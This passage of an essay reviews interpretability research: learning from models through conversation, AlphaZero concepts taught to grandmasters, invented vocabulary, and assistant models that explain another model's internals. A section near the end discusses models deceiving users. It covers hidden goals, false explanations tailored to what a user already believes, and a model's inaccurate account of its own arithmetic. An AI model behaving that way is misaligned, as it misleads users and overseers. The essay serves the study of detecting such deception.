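$$f(x, M'(x)) > f(x, M(x))$$

For example, the model might tell a developer that it understands a code base poorly and ask for documentation. If the developer adds the documentation and more of the model's code works, the conversation has succeeded.

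If the goal is to learn from the model, $f$ describes something about the model that the person wants to understand, such as which answers it would rate as good. The measure is then simulatability, or how well the person predicts $f$ for new cases. For example, people who learn through conversation that the model favours flowery language should be better at predicting its ratings of new answers. When nobody can look up the true value of $f$, Kim and colleagues would instead measure success at a task, such as whether a chess player's rating rises.

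Kim and colleagues regard the ability to improve a system as concrete evidence of understanding. It is weaker evidence than a prediction test, because people can improve a model without understanding it. In the EluciDebug experiment, participants who only filed messages produced the best classifiers when the researchers had the classifiers use every word, yet these participants had the lower mental-model scores. Kim and colleagues anticipate the objection that their approach would only measure model improvement, and reply that proactive help can be added to any method. That may be true, but a study would still need to test people separately to show that they understood more.

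### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

The closest experiment to learning from a model in this way used AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the model for ideas that human players lack and then tried to teach them to grandmasters.

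They represented a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations, meaning a list of numbers $v$ that gives each activation a weight. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with an inferior line it had considered. If $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations $t$ moves into the two lines, the concept must satisfy

$$v \cdot z_t^+ \geq v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for every } t$$

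The preferred line must score at least as high on the concept at every step. If $v$ measured the activity of White's pieces, for example, that activity should stay at least as high along the line White prefers. For concepts that AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Many directions may satisfy these conditions, so the method searches for one with few non-zero weights.

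This produced many candidates, including familiar ideas and ones that applied to a single position. The researchers kept only concepts that were teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version then chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. A concept counted as new if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) reports that the teaching test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates and the novelty test removed 27.1% of the rest.

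In one position, most strong players would capture a pawn with a rook and keep attacking the enemy king. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to move its pieces to the other side of the board. This gives the opponent time to regroup, but it is the only way to keep the advantage. The researchers describe the idea roughly as manoeuvring across the whole board, but say such labels oversimplify.

Four grandmasters took part, all among the world's best players. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The preprint gives their scores:

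| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Three of the players had 12 puzzles in each test and the fourth had 16. Their combined score works out at 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it. All four improved, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle.

The main weakness is the lack of a comparison group for the grandmasters. Without one, the study can't rule out that they learned something more general, such as that AlphaZero's answer is often the move that looks unnatural, or that the new puzzles were easier. The researchers did make a comparison when they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, which improved much less when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A correct answer meant choosing AlphaZero's move, and players sometimes mentioned that move in their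 notes but chose another.

The lessons did not always work. One concept involved gaining space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one such position before the lesson, but after the lesson rejected AlphaZero's move in another because the opponent seemed able to keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept needed more examples.

This is good evidence that people can learn something from a model's internal workings, at least when they are already experts and the subject has clear right answers. It is not a test of agentic interpretability, because AlphaZero could not answer questions or adapt to the player. Kim and colleagues imagine a version that could do both, and that would assess what a player already understands, design puzzles slightly beyond that level and explain each one. An experiment would have to compare this tutor with the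 fixed set of puzzles to show that the conversation helped.

### New words for a model's concepts

A chess player can learn an idea from examples without having a name for it, but discussing an idea usually takes words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and models divide the world into concepts differently, so ordinary words can mislead both. For example, a model may use "good" to describe slightly different answers than a person would. They propose inventing words for such concepts that people and models could use with each other. A useful new word should be general enough to apply in many contexts but precise enough to convey something definite.

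They demonstrated the idea with one word that controls the length of a language model's responses and another that makes its responses more varied. Both words get the model to do what people want, which is the goal of improving the model. Learning a concept from the model is harder. If a new word stood for the model's own notion of a good answer, we would want to know whether people who had learned the word could predict which answers the model would rate highly, and controlling response length does not test that.

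### Can the model be a good teacher?

A teacher needs to know the subject, but language models often can't explain why they behaved as they did. In experiments, models' self-explanations have sometimes helped observers predict a model's behaviour and sometimes misled them. Kim and colleagues accept that models have little insight into their own behaviour, and compare them to native speakers who talk fluently but can't state the rules of their grammar. They argue that the person and the model can discover the reasons together. The person proposes a different input, the model responds to it, and both revise their account.

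This is a good answer for questions that a new input can settle, such as whether parameter names made a model misread a function. But the evidence then comes from the experiment, not from the model's insight. The model contributes by suggesting useful experiments, which another model could also do. Talking to the model is not enough for questions that no change of input can settle, such as which of two methods it used when both give the same sum.

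A model might also mislead people on purpose. Kim and colleagues concede that their approach may not suit such cases, and recommend inspective methods for high-stakes work such as auditing a model for hidden goals. They wrote in 2025 that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and wanted people to catch up while that remained true. They also suggest that questioning a model while altering its internal workings could expose a lie, since the model would have to keep its answers consistent with what the researchers can see. Nobody has shown that this works, and inconsistent answers would not establish deception, because a model with poor insight into itself would also contradict the evidence.

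A subtler risk is that a model can use information about what a user already believes to choose an explanation the user will accept, even if it is false. Similar information can also be useful, as when a user's confusion about negation helps the model choose a better example. Kim and colleagues mention only briefly that a model's representation of its user may affect its behaviour in undesirable ways, and they offer no specific remedy. Their prediction test provides some protection, since a pleasing but false explanation should eventually lead to wrong predictions, while ratings of how helpful the conversation was would provide none. But the prediction test would still miss a false explanation that predicts well, such as Claude's claim that it carried the one.

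Conversations are also hard to reproduce. Kim and colleagues call the person "entangled" in the method, because the person's replies help determine what it produces. They suggest ending each conversation with a written summary that others can read and criticise. They also suggest using language models to simulate users during development, then testing with real people at the end.

A summary written by the model can repeat any mistake the model made in the conversation, so it should at least list the inputs and outputs behind each claim. Simulated users cost less than human participants, but they may not learn as people do, and Hong and Roth's AI judges were poor at predicting how much an explanation helps a person.

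*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) raises several of these problems in a short critique of the proposal. The explanation depends on the path of the conversation, so researchers would struggle to run controlled comparisons or identify what caused an improvement. There are also too many possible conversations to test systematically. A model's fluent reasons may not reflect its computation, or may be invented, especially when someone asks about its limitations.

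Kim and colleagues had already conceded most of this, and the critique reports no new experiment. The critique is most persuasive against relying on self-explanation alone, but the original proposal does not require that. It allows inspective methods to supply evidence during the conversation. The rest of Zhu and colleagues' paper suggests another difficulty. Many current systems consist of several models that plan, use tools and pass work to one another. A mistake in reading an input may not cause a visible failure until several steps later, in another part of the system, and even an honest model with good insight into itself could explain only its own part.

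### Leaving the understanding to an assistant

Another approach gives up the idea that the person should do most of the understanding. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training a separate AI assistant to understand a model's internals and answer people's questions about it. The method has three steps:

1. Choose a task that an assistant could do well only if it had learned something important about the model's internals, such as predicting what will happen when researchers alter them.
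2. Train the assistant on a very large number of examples.
3. Design the assistant so that people can get at what it has learned.

The essay's example is the Predictive Concept Decoder, which has two parts. An encoder reduces the model's activations to a short list of active concepts. A decoder uses that list to predict the model's behaviour or answer a user's questions. The decoder gets no other information about the activations, so a person can inspect the list to see what an answer was based on.

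This avoids some of the problems with self-explanation. The assistant doesn't rely on the model to explain itself, and developers can check the assistant's predictions against what the model does. The assistant should also improve with more data and computing power, whereas people's capacity to study activations is fixed. According to the essay, with enough of both, the assistant should come to understand the model completely.

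The training cannot guarantee that this expectation holds. An assistant rewarded for predicting outputs may learn shortcuts that work on its training examples, or describe one method when the model uses another that gives the same answers. Training it to predict the effects of altering the activations would help, since two methods that produce the same output may respond differently when a researcher disables part of the network. Activation oracles, which are similar tools, did not improve predictions in Karvonen and colleagues' tests, which is a reason for caution.

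The proposal would also change what people know. In Norman's terms, the assistant would have something like the conceptual model of the system, and people would have a mental model of the assistant. They would need to know what they can ask, how often the answers are right and when to check them. Patients rely on radiologists similarly, but other radiologists can read the same scan. If no person understands the model well enough to check the assistant, people would have to rely on experiments or on a second assistant, which might make the same mistakes.

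The essay suggests asking assistants for claims that people can test, rather than answers they can only trust, and rewarding an assistant according to how well a person performs with its help. A language model could replace the person during training, which brings back the problem of simulated users. This reward makes the proposal similar to agentic interpretability, except that the teacher and the subject are different systems.

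What people learned would still depend on how the assistant was rewarded. If the reward measured their performance while the assistant was available, they could do well by copying its answers, much as people with signed bars predicted a classifier's outputs by adding up the bars. Basing the reward on how they did later on new cases, without the assistant, would encourage it to teach. What people learned would also depend on the questions they asked. Someone who asks how a film review classifier handles "never dull" could get a correct answer and confirm it by deleting "never". They would not find out that the classifier also marks down any review that mentions Iran, unless the assistant brought it up.
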